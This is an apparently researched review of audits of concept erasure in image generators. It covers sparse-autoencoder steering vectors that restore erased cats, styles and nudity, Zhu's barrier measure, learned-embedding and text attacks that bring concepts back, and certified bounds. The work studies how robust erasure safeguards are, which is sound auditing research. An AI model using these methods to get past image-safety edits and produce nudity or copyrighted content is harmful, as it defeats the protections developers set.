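At every position and every denoising step, the procedure rescales the activation $h$ using the mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ of each of its numbers, and encodes the result as feature strengths $z$. It adds $\beta\pi$ to those strengths and decodes them. It also adds back the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct:

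$$\tilde h=\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \tilde h'=\big[W_d(z+\beta\pi)+b_d\big]+\big[\tilde h-(W_dz+b_d)\big]$$

The terms $W_dz$ and $b_d$ appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave $\tilde h+\beta W_d\pi$. Undoing the rescaling gives

$$h'=\mu+\sigma\odot\big(\tilde h+\beta W_d\pi\big)=h+\beta\,\sigma\odot(W_d\pi)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors number by number. The added term doesn't depend on the activation, the prompt, the position or the denoising step. The encoder has dropped out entirely, so an auditor could compute the vector once and generate images without running the SAE.

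Suppose there are only two cat features, with contrasts of 0.5 and 0.25 and directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), and every spread is 1. At strength 4, the added vector is $4\times(0.5,\,0.15,\,0.2)=(2,\,0.6,\,0.8)$. An activation of (3, 2, 0.5) becomes (5, 2.6, 1.3), and one of (0, 1, 4) becomes (2, 1.6, 4.8). Every position gets the same addition, whether it is where the cat's ear would go or on the sidewalk behind it. The vector contains no information about layout, so if a whole cat appears, the arrangement of its parts must come from the rest of the generation process.

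Shi and colleagues add the vector only when the model makes its prediction with the prompt. The sampler then takes the difference between this prediction and the one made without the prompt and multiplies it by 7.5, which also amplifies the vector's effect.

Adding back what the SAE missed affects the results. In an earlier version of the pipeline, Shi and colleagues passed a UCE model's activations through SAEs trained on the original model and kept only the reconstruction. Cats returned in 16% to 34% of images with nothing added. Reconstructing activations from the original model's features apparently moves them partway back toward the original model. With the missing part restored and the cat vector added, cats appeared in 77% to 89% of images, whether the most heavily used dictionary explained 47% or 78% of the variation. Without the missing part, the rate ranged from 36% to 95%.

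The added vectors rarely pushed individual values outside the edited model's usual range. On average, 0.42% of values fell outside it, compared with 0.22% without an intervention. The steering that Cassano and colleagues linked to visible artifacts was much more disruptive.

### The main experiment

Shi and colleagues ran this test on 67 of the 78 pairs of concept and erasure method, leaving out those with too few eligible cases. The concepts were four objects, four painters' styles, four copyrighted characters or logos, and nudity.

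The audit tested each concept on a kind of scene it hadn't used to find features or choose the strength. For cats, it used street scenes to help find the features, bad-weather scenes to choose the strength, and close-up portraits for the test. It used the same seeds throughout. The test sets were small, with 16 to 40 cases per pair.

For each pair, Shi and colleagues tried seven strengths from 0.5 to 32 and kept the one that gave the highest average detector score. The matched control used the same strength and contrast values, but assigned the values to randomly chosen features. They counted a pair as recovered if the share of images in which the detector found the concept was at least 20 percentage points higher with the selected features than with the random ones, and a paired statistical test also favoured the selected features.

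They ran the whole procedure twice, ranking the blocks once by contrast and once by relative size. The last column gives the number of pairs that also passed a check, described below, that the restored images kept the rest of the scene.

| Concepts | Pairs audited | Recovered, contrast ranking | Recovered, relative ranking | Recovered under either | Scene also kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 23 | 15 | 20 | 21 | 16 |
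| Nudity | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Styles | 19 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Copyrighted | 20 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| All | 67 | 22 | 37 | 40 | 31 |

The audit recovered 26 of the 28 pairs for objects and nudity, but only 14 of the 39 for styles and copyrighted concepts. All five recovered style pairs involve Georges Seurat, who painted with small dots. The total of 40 is somewhat inflated because each pair had two chances to be recovered on the same test scenes. The relative ranking alone recovered 37.

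Adding features back restored cats in 76% of images from the UCE model with the contrast ranking and in 68% with the relative ranking. The random features never restored them. For SDErasure, the rates were 81% and 6%, so an auditor who had tried only the relative ranking would have concluded that cats couldn't be restored. The two rankings also led to different dictionaries, features and strengths, so the choice of blocks may not be the only cause of the gap.

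ESD-u resisted restoration best. The contrast ranking recovered none of ESD-u's 13 pairs and the relative ranking recovered five, while cats returned in at most 10% of images. The other five methods edited only cross-attention, so later layers could presumably respond to the added vector much as they did in the original model, whereas ESD-u changed many of those layers.

The intervention usually worked better early in denoising than late. In a set of 72 audits, adding the vector at every step brought the concept back in 24% of images on average, compared with 19% when it was added only in the first half of the steps and 9% only in the second half. For Seurat's style, adding it in the second half mostly worked better. In one audit of ESD-x, the rate for that style was 6% for the first half and 88% for the second. This pattern fits Tinaz and colleagues' finding that the objects in a picture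 take shape before its style does.

### Other directions

Random features are an easy control to beat. Shi and colleagues therefore tried other directions with the same access to the edited model, scaled to be comparable in size:

- The SAeUron direction uses the importance score from Cywiński and Deja to choose the features, and adds their values from the original model instead of suppressing them.
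- The largest-contrast direction uses the features with the biggest difference between the two prompts, whether or not the edit weakened them.
- The dense direction is the original model's average activation on the concept's prompts minus its average on the partner prompts, with no SAE involved.
- The probe direction comes from the weights of a linear probe.
- The wrong-concept direction comes from an audit of something else, such as trucks when the erased concept is a cat.

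The table shows the percentage of images in which the detector found the erased concept. All columns but the last refer to the blocks chosen by the relative ranking.

| Direction | Average | Objects | Styles | Copyrighted | Nudity | Average, contrast ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE-Audit | 40 | 68 | 24 | 17 | 66 | 21 |
| SAeUron features | 35 | 62 | 22 | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| Largest contrast | 22 | 57 | 8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
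| Dense | 20 | 20 | 37 | 4 | 18 | 7 |
| Linear probe | 5 | 7 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Wrong concept | 4 | 4 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Random features | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

Vectors of similar size built from random features or the wrong concept rarely produce a cat, which is good evidence that the content of the direction matters.

An auditor may not need to compare the two models to find a good direction. Cywiński and Deja's SAeUron score requires only the original model, and the features it selected did almost as well as SAE-Audit's. SAE-Audit's lead comes mostly from nudity, and the SAeUron features had the higher rate on 23 of the 67 pairs. The SAeUron features also did better in a later test on cats erased with UCE, where Shi and colleagues used the same blocks, dictionaries and strength for both sets. The detector found a cat in 21 of 48 images with the SAeUron features and in 8 of 48 with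 SAE-Audit's.

Still, knowing which features the edit weakened helps. When Shi and colleagues ranked features only by how specific they were to cats, a cat appeared in 1 of the 48 images. Adding more of a signal that the edited model still has evidently does little. When they ran the main experiment with features that had kept their contrast after the edit, these restored the concept in 4% of images on average under the contrast ranking, compared with 22% for the weakened features, and recovered only 3 of the 67 pairs.

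The dense direction did best on styles. It brought Monet back in 88% of images from the ESD-u model and Van Gogh in 65% from the UCE model, compared with 0% and 15% for SAE-Audit. Of the 14 pairs for Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner, the dense direction recovered nine and SAE-Audit recovered none. The recovered images had the right brushwork but not the right composition. A painter's style may involve small changes to very many features, in which case ten features per block would leave most of it out.

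For objects, the sparse directions worked much better than the dense one. *AxBench* (2025) found the opposite in language models, where even simple baselines steered better than SAEs.

Failing to restore a concept with any of these directions is weak evidence that the concept can't return. Shi and colleagues also tried attacks that use more information about the concept. An embedding learned from 25 reference images brought the erased concept back in 66% of images on average, and did better than SAE-Audit's contrast-ranked direction on 58 of the 67 pairs. It recovered Van Gogh and Pikachu from models in which the fixed vector had almost no effect.

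Some of the failures are due to the choice of blocks. Shi and colleagues ran the original model alongside the edited one and copied its activations into the same three blocks at every step. Cats came back in 89% of images from the ESD-x model and 92% from the UCE model. Van Gogh's style never came back in images from the ESD-x model, although fine-tuning the weights restored it in every test image. Since even the original model's complete activations at those blocks didn't restore the style, choosing better features there probably wouldn't have helped.

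### Fur without a cat

Most of these results depend on a detector, and a detector can respond to part of a concept. In some failed attempts to restore cats, fur filled the frame, or an eye and a nose appeared at the edge of the picture. The detector's estimated probability of a cat rose from about zero to between 0.1 and 0.2. These images fell below the cutoff of 0.25 and didn't count as successes, but they raised the average score, which Shi and colleagues used to choose the strength of the intervention. The selection could therefore favour a strength that produces a lot of fur over one that produces a few complete cats.

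Image classifiers have long relied on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and colleagues (2018) tested a standard classifier on an image with the shape of a cat and the skin texture of an elephant. The classifier gave "Indian elephant" the highest probability, 63.9%. According to *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), newer networks use shape more than earlier ones did but still rely on texture much more than people do.

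The benchmark *EMMA* checked three classifiers against human labels on images from models edited to remove bicycles, backpacks, cats or fire hydrants. All three did well on the original model's images but much worse on the edited models' images. ML-Decoder was the most accurate, and Shi and colleagues used it for bicycles, trucks and fire hydrants. For cats they kept an ImageNet classifier because they had set its cutoff in a pilot study.

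A detector can correctly find the restored concept in an image that otherwise fails to match the prompt. Under the relative ranking, bicycles returned in 100% of images for all five erasure methods tested. However, the prompts asked for a person with a bicycle. ML-Decoder found a person in at least 99% of the images from the original and edited models, but in only 1% of the restored ones, because bicycle frames had filled the picture and replaced the rider.

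The scene check in the first table is meant to catch such cases. It uses CLIP to compare the restored image with the edited model's image. Their similarity must be at least 90% of the similarity between the original and edited models' images. This check reduced the number of recovered pairs from 40 to 31. It can reject an image that has lost its rider, but it doesn't measure whether the restored object is complete or the style is right.

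All five Seurat pairs passed. Shi and colleagues then gave the style detector another label, "a pointillist painting", and rescored the images for two of the pairs. The share it identified as Seurat fell from 94% to 19% for ESD-x and from 78% to 22% for UCE. For the original model's images, it fell only from 88% to 75% in one case and stayed at 89% in the other. The intervention had restored Seurat's dots more than his way of composing a picture.

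### Tests on new images

Shi and colleagues describe the main experiment as exploratory because test results had influenced its design. In the pilot study, they switched from mean to median contrasts after a tiny gain on the tuning scenes, then switched back when the median did worse on the test scenes. They ran most of the audits with the relative ranking after seeing how the contrast ranking had done on the same scenes. They settled on the rule for the scene check after looking at eleven audits, and changed an eligibility threshold for Kirchner when too few cases qualified.

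They therefore ran two more tests, fixing the vectors, strength and cutoffs before generating the test images. In a separate evaluation, three people judged images from the cat audit. An image passed if at least two of them agreed on each of three points: that it showed a cat, that the other objects and the setting matched the prompt, and that everything was arranged as described.

| Test | Original model | Edited model | Random features added | Concept's features added |
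|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats in new scenes, detector | 21 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Cats, human raters | 16 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| English springers on FLUX, detector | 26 of 48 | 6 of 48 | 8 of 48 | 11 of 48 |

The new cat test used UCE again. Shi and colleagues had to rebuild the audit from public weights because the original checkpoints and dictionaries were no longer available. The gain over random features was real, at 14.6 percentage points, but would not have counted as a recovery in the main experiment, where the same method and concept had given 76%.

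Some of the drop comes from counting every image in the new test, where the original model itself passed only 21 times. The main experiment kept only cases in which the original model clearly drew a cat. But 7 is only a third of 21, so this filter can't explain the whole difference. The scenes may also have mattered. The earlier test used close-up portraits, and a vector that adds the same thing at every position may work better when a cat nearly fills the picture.

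The human ratings are the best evidence that the intervention can restore a complete cat. The raters recognised a cat in 12 of the 20 restored images, compared with 2 of the 20 with random features. The two groups scored the same on setting and arrangement, so the added vector didn't damage the rest of the scene more often than the random one. The raters also recognised a cat in 18 of the original model's 20 images. If these images were similar to those in the new detector test, the cutoff of 0.25 probably missed many recognisable cats. The ratings cover only 20 images per group, one concept and one erasure method.

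The test on FLUX.1-schnell, a newer generator built on a transformer, gave a much weaker result. Shi and colleagues erased English springers, a breed of dog, with the method from *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026). Like UCE, this method calculates the new weights directly, and its designers apply it to FLUX's embedding layers rather than its attention blocks. The edited model still drew the breed in 6 of 48 images before any features were added back. Adding the selected features raised this to 11, and adding random ones raised it to 8.

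The detector's average probability for the breed followed the same pattern, at 0.062 for the edited model, 0.107 with random features and 0.142 with the selected ones. Random features therefore produced more than half of the increase. The difference between selected and random features was consistent enough across scenes that it probably wasn't due to chance. Even so, this is weak support for using the audit on current generators. The dictionaries were trained for only 500 steps, compared with 8,000 in the main experiment, so longer training might give better results.

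### Cats on prompts for dogs

In every test so far, the prompt named the erased concept. Shi and colleagues also took a cat direction from a pilot audit of ESD-x and added it while the edited model generated images from prompts for dogs or trucks. For each prompt, the table shows how many of the 40 images contained the requested object and how many contained a cat, according to the detector.

| Model | Dog prompts: dog | Dog prompts: cat | Truck prompts: truck | Truck prompts: cat |
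|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 1 | 40 | 0 |
| Edited | 32 | 2 | 40 | 0 |
| Edited, random features added | 35 | 3 | 25 | 0 |
| Edited, cat features added | 20 | 29 | 22 | 5 |

With the cat features added, the model drew cats in 29 of the 40 images that were supposed to show dogs, so the direction can produce a cat without the word "cat". That is less surprising given that Shi and colleagues built the direction from contrasts between cat and dog prompts (the values in $\pi$). Adding these values to a picture of a dog should make it more like a cat and less like a dog.

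The contrast did not involve trucks, and cats appeared in only five of those images, mostly large close-ups of a single object. Trucks disappeared almost as often with random features as with cat features. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage to the requested object depends on the size of the added vector, while whether cats appear depends on its direction.

The result also limits what Shi and colleagues conclude from the whole audit. The vector carries information about cats from the original model, so a restored cat shows that the edited model responds to that information, but not how much of it the model had kept. They leave open whether the vector strengthens a signal that the edit had weakened, bypasses the place where the edit blocks it, or supplies enough information for the model to draw a cat that it could no longer draw unaided.

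## Measuring how hard an edited model must be pushed

Shi and colleagues brought a cat back by adding a vector from the original model, but they couldn't tell how much of the cat came from the edited model itself. Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, addresses this problem by measuring how much help the edited model needs. The audit pushes the model a little at every denoising step until the erased concept appears, searches for the smallest push that works, and reports its size, called the barrier. This requires white-box access to the edited model, but no sparse autoencoder, attack prompt, or weights from the original model, although Zhu did use the original model to make reference pictures for the nudity audit.

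### From a probability to a push

Suppose that someone gives an edited model the prompt "a photo of a church" many times, with different noise each time. Let $E$ be the event that the finished picture shows a church. Zhu would like to know

$$\mathcal B(E)=-\log P(E),$$

the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model produces the concept. The unit is the nat. A probability of 10% is 2.3 nats, and one in a million is 13.8. Counting images works for the first but not for the second, because $N$ images without a church only show that the probability is probably below about $3/N$.

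Control theory offers a way to replace the counting with pushing. The derivation assumes a sampler that adds some fresh noise at every step, so that each picture is the end of a random path. Let $P$ be the distribution of these paths, and $Q^u$ their distribution after the auditor adds a push $u_t$ along the way. The difference between the two is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q^u\Vert P)=\mathbb E_{Q^u}\Big[\tfrac12\int_0^T\lVert u_t\rVert^2\,dt\Big].$$

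The left side is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The right side is half the squared size of the push, added up over the path and averaged over all pushed paths. A theorem from Boué and Dupuis (1998), in *A variational representation for certain functionals of Brownian motion*, connects this cost to probabilities. For any bounded penalty $F$ on the path,

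$$-\log\mathbb E_P\big[e^{-F}\big]=\inf_u\,\mathbb E_{Q^u}\Big[\tfrac12\int_0^T\lVert u_t\rVert^2\,dt+F\Big].$$

The left side involves only the model's ordinary paths. The right side is the lowest achievable total of pushing cost and penalty. Now let the penalty be zero for pictures of a church and enormous for all others. Then $e^{-F}$ is 1 for churches and almost 0 otherwise, so the left side becomes $-\log P(E)$, and the right side becomes the cost of the cheapest push that always ends in a church:

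$$\mathcal B(E)=\inf_{u:\,Q^u(E)=1}\mathrm{KL}(Q^u\Vert P).$$

A simpler example is a particle that moves at random along a line for one unit of time. Its final position has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and it ends beyond 2 with probability 2.3%, or $-\ln 0.023 \approx 3.8$ nats. A steady push of size 2 takes only $\tfrac12\times2^2=2$ nats, but it gets the particle past 2 only half the time. The smallest push that always succeeds must depend on the particle's current position, and it takes 3.8 nats on average.

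### The practical estimate

Nobody can compute this minimum exactly for an image generator. Zhu instead searches for one push vector per denoising step that minimises

$$\Delta S=\min_u\Big[\tfrac12\sum_t\lVert u_t\rVert^2\Delta t+\lambda\max\big(0,\;\tau-h(x)\big)\Big],$$

where $h(x)$ is a detector's score for the finished picture $x$, $\tau$ is the score it has to reach, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for falling short. The search goes as follows:

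1. The edited model generates a picture in 20 steps from a prompt that names the concept, with a push added to its noise prediction at each step.
2. The detector scores the picture.
3. An optimiser works backwards from the score through all 20 steps and adjusts the pushes, leaving the model's weights alone.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, often 60, the audit averages the cost over the seeds for which the concept appeared.

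A search like this can find pictures that fool a detector, so the main version requires two detectors to agree:

$$h_{\text{dual}}(x)=\min\big(h_{\text{CLIP}}(x)-\tau_c,\;s\,[m_{\text{DINO}}(x)-\tau_d]\big).$$

CLIP compares the picture with text. DINOv2, an image network trained without captions, compares it with two averages, one of pictures that show the concept and one of pictures that don't, and $m_{\text{DINO}}$ measures how much closer it is to the first. The constant $s$ puts the two scores on a similar scale. The formula takes the smaller score, so a high result requires high scores from both detectors. But both detectors guide the search, so neither is an independent check on the result. Some of the final pictures from ESD models are visibly degraded, and one is nearly blank.

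Unlike the theory, Zhu's search uses a sampler that adds no noise after the start, so the push only has to work for one known path at a time. This can make the estimate too low, and in the particle example it would give 2 nats instead of 3.8. The estimate can also be too high, because the search may stop at a much larger push than necessary. Zhu describes the estimate as an upper bound on the barrier, but that would hold only for a push that succeeded on every random path.

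The pushes have most of their effect early. When Zhu removed the first half of the push from a UCE model with parachutes erased, the parachute came back in only a third of runs, while removing the second half made no difference. A RECE model with churches erased, however, needed both halves. The stronger effect of early pushes fits the earlier finding that the objects in a picture take shape at the start of denoising.

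### Comparing barriers with leak rates

To test whether the barrier predicts how often an erased concept still appears, Zhu generated 1,500 images from each model with ordinary prompts for that concept and counted how many showed it. Zhu used NudeNet to detect nudity and an ImageNet classifier to detect objects, counting an object as present if it was among the classifier's top five predictions. Neither detector was used to compute the barrier. The last column converts each leak rate to nats.

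| Concept | Method | Barrier | Images with the concept, % (95% interval) | Leak rate in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | None | about 0 | 88.2 (86.5–89.8) | 0.1 |
| Nudity | SLD | near 0 | 85.5 (83.7–87.3) | 0.2 |
| Nudity | UCE | 3.9 | 16.4 (14.6–18.4) | 1.8 |
| Nudity | ESD | 75.5 | 9.8 (8.3–11.4) | 2.3 |
| Nudity | RECE | 224.5 | 1.4 (0.9–2.1) | 4.3 |
| Church | UCE | 75.9 | 85.9 (84.1–87.7) | 0.2 |
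| Church | RECE | 279.4 | 7.0 (5.8–8.4) | 2.7 |
| Garbage truck | UCE | 90.0 | 76.7 (74.4–78.8) | 0.3 |
| Garbage truck | RECE | 268.7 | 1.3 (0.8–2.0) | 4.3 |
| Parachute | UCE | 156.3 | 21.4 (19.3–23.6) | 1.5 |
| Parachute | RECE | 283.8 | 1.3 (0.8–2.1) | 4.3 |

Across 18 pairs of concept and method, the rank correlation between barrier and leak rate was −0.76, with a 95% interval from −0.92 to −0.69. In all 18 comparisons between two methods that had erased the same concept, the model with the higher barrier leaked less.

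The intervals account for sampling error in the 1,500 images but not for the detector's mistakes. If NudeNet detects 90% to 98% of nudity and wrongly flags 1% to 5% of other images, UCE's true rate is between 12.3% and 17.3%, while RECE's is below 0.5% and may be zero. The ranking of the methods is more certain than the rates. Zhu rescored the images with two other nudity detectors. One flagged far more images than NudeNet, but both produced the same ranking.

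Zhu also tested SLD on a benchmark of 931 less explicit prompts, where it leaked on only 14.1%, about a sixth of its rate on explicit prompts. Most of that difference arises because the original model's rate was also lower on the benchmark, at 19.7% compared with 88.2%. Zhu attributes the difference to SLD's low barrier, arguing that the method suppresses nudity only near the prompts it was tuned for. SLD cut the original rate by about 28% on the benchmark and 3% on explicit prompts, so its protection does depend on the prompt, but much less than the sixfold difference suggests.

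### Why only the ranking counts

The barrier doesn't equal $-\log P(E)$, which is given in the last column of the table. For nudity, the barriers are 3.9, 75.5 and 224.5 nats, while the last column has 1.8, 2.3 and 4.3. A barrier of 75.5 nats would imply a probability of about one in $10^{33}$, but the ESD model produced nudity in about one image in ten. Zhu accepts that the absolute values aren't calibrated and bases every claim on ranks.

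Even the ranks are reliable only for comparing models with the same concept erased. The UCE church model and the ESD nudity model have almost the same barrier, but the first leaked in 85.9% of images and the second in 9.8%. A UCE model with gas pumps erased had a barrier of 286, the highest in the table, but leaked in 26% of images.

The values also depend on how long the search runs. Going from 60 to 150 rounds lowered the barrier from 240 to 146 for churches erased with RECE, from 249 to 122 for garbage trucks erased with RECE, and from 250 to 143 for parachutes erased with UCE. The church model had the lowest barrier of the three at 60 rounds and the highest at 150, which contradicts Zhu's statement that the ordering didn't change. Restarting the search moves the result by 8 to 38 nats, so these small gaps between the three models mean little. Most gaps between methods for the same concept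 are far larger. The gap for parachutes is less certain, since the UCE model's barrier was 156 in one run and 250 in another with the same nominal number of rounds, against 284 for RECE.

### How demanding the validation was

The record of 18 out of 18 is less impressive than it looks, because eleven of the comparisons involve SLD, which hardly erased anything. Four of the other seven compare UCE with RECE on objects, and for three of those objects the UCE edit had failed, leaving the concept in more than three quarters of images. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports a similar failure, with golf balls in 80% of a UCE model's images before any attack, and suggests the settings and the format of the text embeddings as possible causes. UCE suppressed objects much better in Lu and colleagues' tests.

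The three weight edits for nudity are a better test because they all suppressed most of the nudity, but three models is a very small sample.

Zhu also computed a much simpler measure, the distance each edit had moved the key and value matrices from their original weights, which did nearly as well as the barrier. For a concept left out of the fitting, the distance correctly predicted the order of leak rates in 18 of 19 pairs, and the barrier in 18 of 18. Perhaps the barrier mostly reflects how large an edit was. It still has some advantages over the distance, which requires the original weights and is always zero for SLD.

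Predicting a leak rate from the barrier saves little time over measuring it directly. Generating and checking 1,500 images takes a few minutes on one graphics card, about as long as computing a barrier. The barrier would be more useful for things that ordinary sampling can't detect, such as very rare failures.

For rare failures, the push itself can help. An auditor can generate images with the push on, count those that show the concept, and give each one a weight that corrects for the push:

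$$P(E)=\mathbb E_{Q^u}\Big[\mathbf 1_E\,\frac{dP}{dQ^u}\Big].$$

Here $\mathbf 1_E$ is 1 if the concept appears and 0 if not, and the fraction is the probability of the path without the push divided by its probability with it. This method, importance sampling, gives a probability and not just a rank. Zhu tested it on a two-dimensional toy model, where it estimated a probability of $2.9\times10^{-9}$ for an event that never occurred in 200,000 ordinary samples. An image generator has thousands of dimensions, so a few paths with huge weights could dominate the estimate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the same idea to language models, steering a model's activations to make harmful answers common and then reweighting the answers to estimate how often the unsteered model would give them.

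### Using the audit to repair a model

Zhu also used the audit's results to improve the edits. The repair starts with the pictures produced by the smallest pushes and those that detectors flagged during ordinary sampling. For each picture, the procedure learns word embeddings that make the model reproduce it. A least-squares edit like UCE's then erases about ten of these embeddings. Zhu used separate sets of seeds for collecting the pictures, tuning the edit and testing it.

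Three controls used the same kind of edit without information from the audit. The table shows the percentage of 1,500 new images in which the concept appeared, with 95% intervals.

| What the extra edit erased | Nudity, UCE model | Church, RECE model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.2 (14.4–18.2) | 7.1 (5.8–8.5) |
| Embeddings from the audit | 0.0 (0.0–0.25) | 2.1 (1.5–3.0) |
| The concept's name again | 7.1 (5.9–8.6) | 28.5 (26.3–30.9) |
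| One adversarial embedding | 87.2 (85.4–88.8) | 9.5 (8.0–11.1) |
| Ten random directions | 1.4 (0.9–2.1) | 8.8 (7.4–10.3) |

After the repair, one detector found no nudity in the UCE model's images, and a second found it in only 0.1%, down from 21.8%. But random directions also lowered that rate to 1.4%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the audit. The church and golf ball results are better evidence for the audit. Every control made the church leak worse, and the golf ball rate fell from about 81% to 4.1% with the audit's embeddings but only to 53.8% with random directions.

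The church repair failed two of the four criteria Zhu had set in advance, the limits on the leak rate and on changes to unrelated pictures. The FID between unrelated pictures before and after the repair was 89, above the limit of 46. A gentler version had nearly the same leak rate with an FID of 61. Another version left a church in just one of 1,500 images, but its FID was 288.

None of the controls used the flagged pictures alone, so the comparison can't show whether the pushes added anything to what ordinary sampling had found. Zhu also scored the repairs by ordinary sampling, not text attacks.

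### High barriers and text attacks

According to Zhu, a high barrier means that an edit has removed the concept from the model's denoising process, while a low one means that the edit only blocks the prompt. Text attacks give reason to doubt this interpretation. Across 31 edited models, barriers correlated with resistance to text attacks (0.74), but attacks still succeeded on some models with high barriers. Lu and colleagues' learned embeddings brought concepts back in more than half of the images from both RECE, which has the highest barriers, and ESD-x, the version of ESD that Zhu audited.

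These results are compatible because the search for the cheapest push keeps the prompt fixed. A model can be very unlikely to draw a church for one prompt and quite likely to draw it for another. Zhu gives a formula for combining the barriers $\mathcal B(c)$ of different prompts $c$ when users choose prompts with distribution $\pi$:

$$\mathcal B_\pi=-\log\mathbb E_{c\sim\pi}\big[e^{-\mathcal B(c)}\big].$$

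If two equally common prompts have barriers of 2 and 100, the result is 2.7, so the easier prompt almost entirely determines it. An attacker looks for such a prompt, and an audit that tries only ordinary prompts will miss it.

A high barrier is weak evidence, because a longer search might find a smaller push that works. When the search failed, as it did for three of five ESD models with the two-detector test, Zhu recorded the size of the push in the best failed attempt. A low barrier is more informative because, if both detectors are right about the picture, the auditor has an example of a small push that brings the concept back.

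The method also has to change before it can cover current generators. Flow-matching models such as FLUX normally generate images without adding noise along the way, so they lack the random paths used in the derivation. Zhu suggests adding a little noise or measuring changes to the starting noise instead. Zhu's audit found the same pattern of results on a smaller, distilled version of Stable Diffusion, but that model shares its latent space and text encoder with the larger one.

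### Other measures of what remains

An earlier measure already looked at the starting noise. Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, took pictures of an erased concept and ran the edited model's sampler backwards to find noise that would regenerate each one. They then asked how unusual that noise was:

$$d=\frac{\mathrm{EMD}(L_E,\,L_{\mathcal N})}{\mathrm{EMD}(L_R,\,L_{\mathcal N})}$$

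$L_E$ is the distribution of negative log-likelihoods for the noise that produces pictures of the erased concept, $L_R$ is the same for ordinary reference pictures, and $L_{\mathcal N}$ is the same for randomly drawn noise. EMD, the earth mover's distance, measures how much one distribution has to shift to match another. A value near 1 means pictures of the erased concept require no more unusual noise than other pictures. Across nine erasure methods and six concepts, the highest value was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD, and many values were close to the unedited model's.

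Such noise can encode the picture itself, as in Weng and colleagues' tests. *TINA+* (2026) tries to exclude these false positives. It searches for the noise without any text and penalises paths whose energy falls far below what diffusion normally produces.

*No Concept Escapes the Audit* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the edited model a partly denoised latent that contains information about the concept and computes two scores for how well the model completes it. Among ESD, UCE and RECE, RECE did best for nudity on the confidence score, where lower is better, as it did on Zhu's barrier. Yet text attacks on the same RECE model succeeded in 71.6% to 83.2% of cases. Deng and colleagues' own method did far better on both scores (0.21 for confidence), but they had designed its training around this kind of audit.

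A third approach tries to put a ceiling on the leak rate. Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026), in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, first show why attack success rates are hard to interpret. With 100 attack queries, they got no sexual images from a UCE model. With 10,000 queries, the success rate was 65%, and it was still rising. They therefore sample text embeddings around the concept's own embedding and bound the probability $p$ that one of them produces the concept:

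$$p\le\hat p_{\text{prompt}}+\hat p_{\text{image}}+\varepsilon\quad\text{with 99\% confidence.}$$

The first term is the share of sampled embeddings that a classifier no longer recognises as the concept. To be cautious, the method counts all of these as failures. The second term is the share of generated images that show the concept, and $\varepsilon$ allows for sampling error and the classifiers' mistakes. For violence in the unedited SDXL-Turbo, the bound is $0.268+0.158+0.311=0.737$. Only 0.158 of that comes from images the classifier labelled violent, so a high bound may be due more to the classifiers than to the model.

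The bound also covers only the average over the sampled embeddings, while an attacker would choose the worst one. In 32 of 36 comparisons, the bound was above the success rate of every attack tested. In the other four, at least one attack exceeded it, and Mansi and colleagues suggest that their search direction had missed the incoherent prompts those attacks used.

Which method erases best depends on the measure. The first two rows of the table are for nudity, and the last two average over hateful, sexual and violent content.

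| Measure | Generator | Better if | ESD | UCE | RECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | higher | 75.5 | 3.9 | 224.5 |
| Confidence score | SDXL | lower | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Upper bound | SD-Turbo | lower | 0.208 | 0.492 | – |
| Upper bound | SDXL-Turbo | lower | 0.546 | 0.309 | – |

ESD does better than UCE in the first and third rows and worse in the other two, although the difference in the second row is small. The order changes between two generators even under the same measure, so a developer can't use a ranking made on another model to choose an eraser.

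Two further measures concern training. *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) defines leakage as the information that a model's images still carry about the concept, and bounds it by how often a classifier fails to detect the concept. It uses this as a training goal, not to audit finished models. *Projected Gradient Unlearning* counts the training images needed to bring a concept back. Fifty images were enough to bring back golf balls erased with ESD-u. This count is easier to interpret than a barrier in nats, but it applies only to someone who can retrain the model.

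## Checking models trained on filtered data

The audits described so far examine models that learned a concept before someone tried to erase it. A developer can instead remove the concept's images from the training data so that the model doesn't learn it. OpenAI did this with violent and sexual images for DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that the company filtered the data because a developer can always teach a model new things later, but making it forget is much harder.

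OpenAI set its filters to miss as little prohibited content as possible, which caused many false alarms. The filters removed about 5% of a dataset of hundreds of millions of images, and most of the removed images broke no rule. To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier generator, GLIDE, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. The filtered copy produced less explicit content when prompted for it, but its images for the prompt "a ceo" were almost all of men. The filters had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%, possibly because the dataset showed women in more sexualised contexts. OpenAI corrected for this by giving extra weight in training to the kinds of image that the filters had made rarer, which brought the frequencies of both words to within about 1% of their levels in the unfiltered data. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*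 reports that, for DALL·E 3, the company loosened the broad filters and added narrower ones for content such as graphic sexual images, partly to keep more pictures of women.

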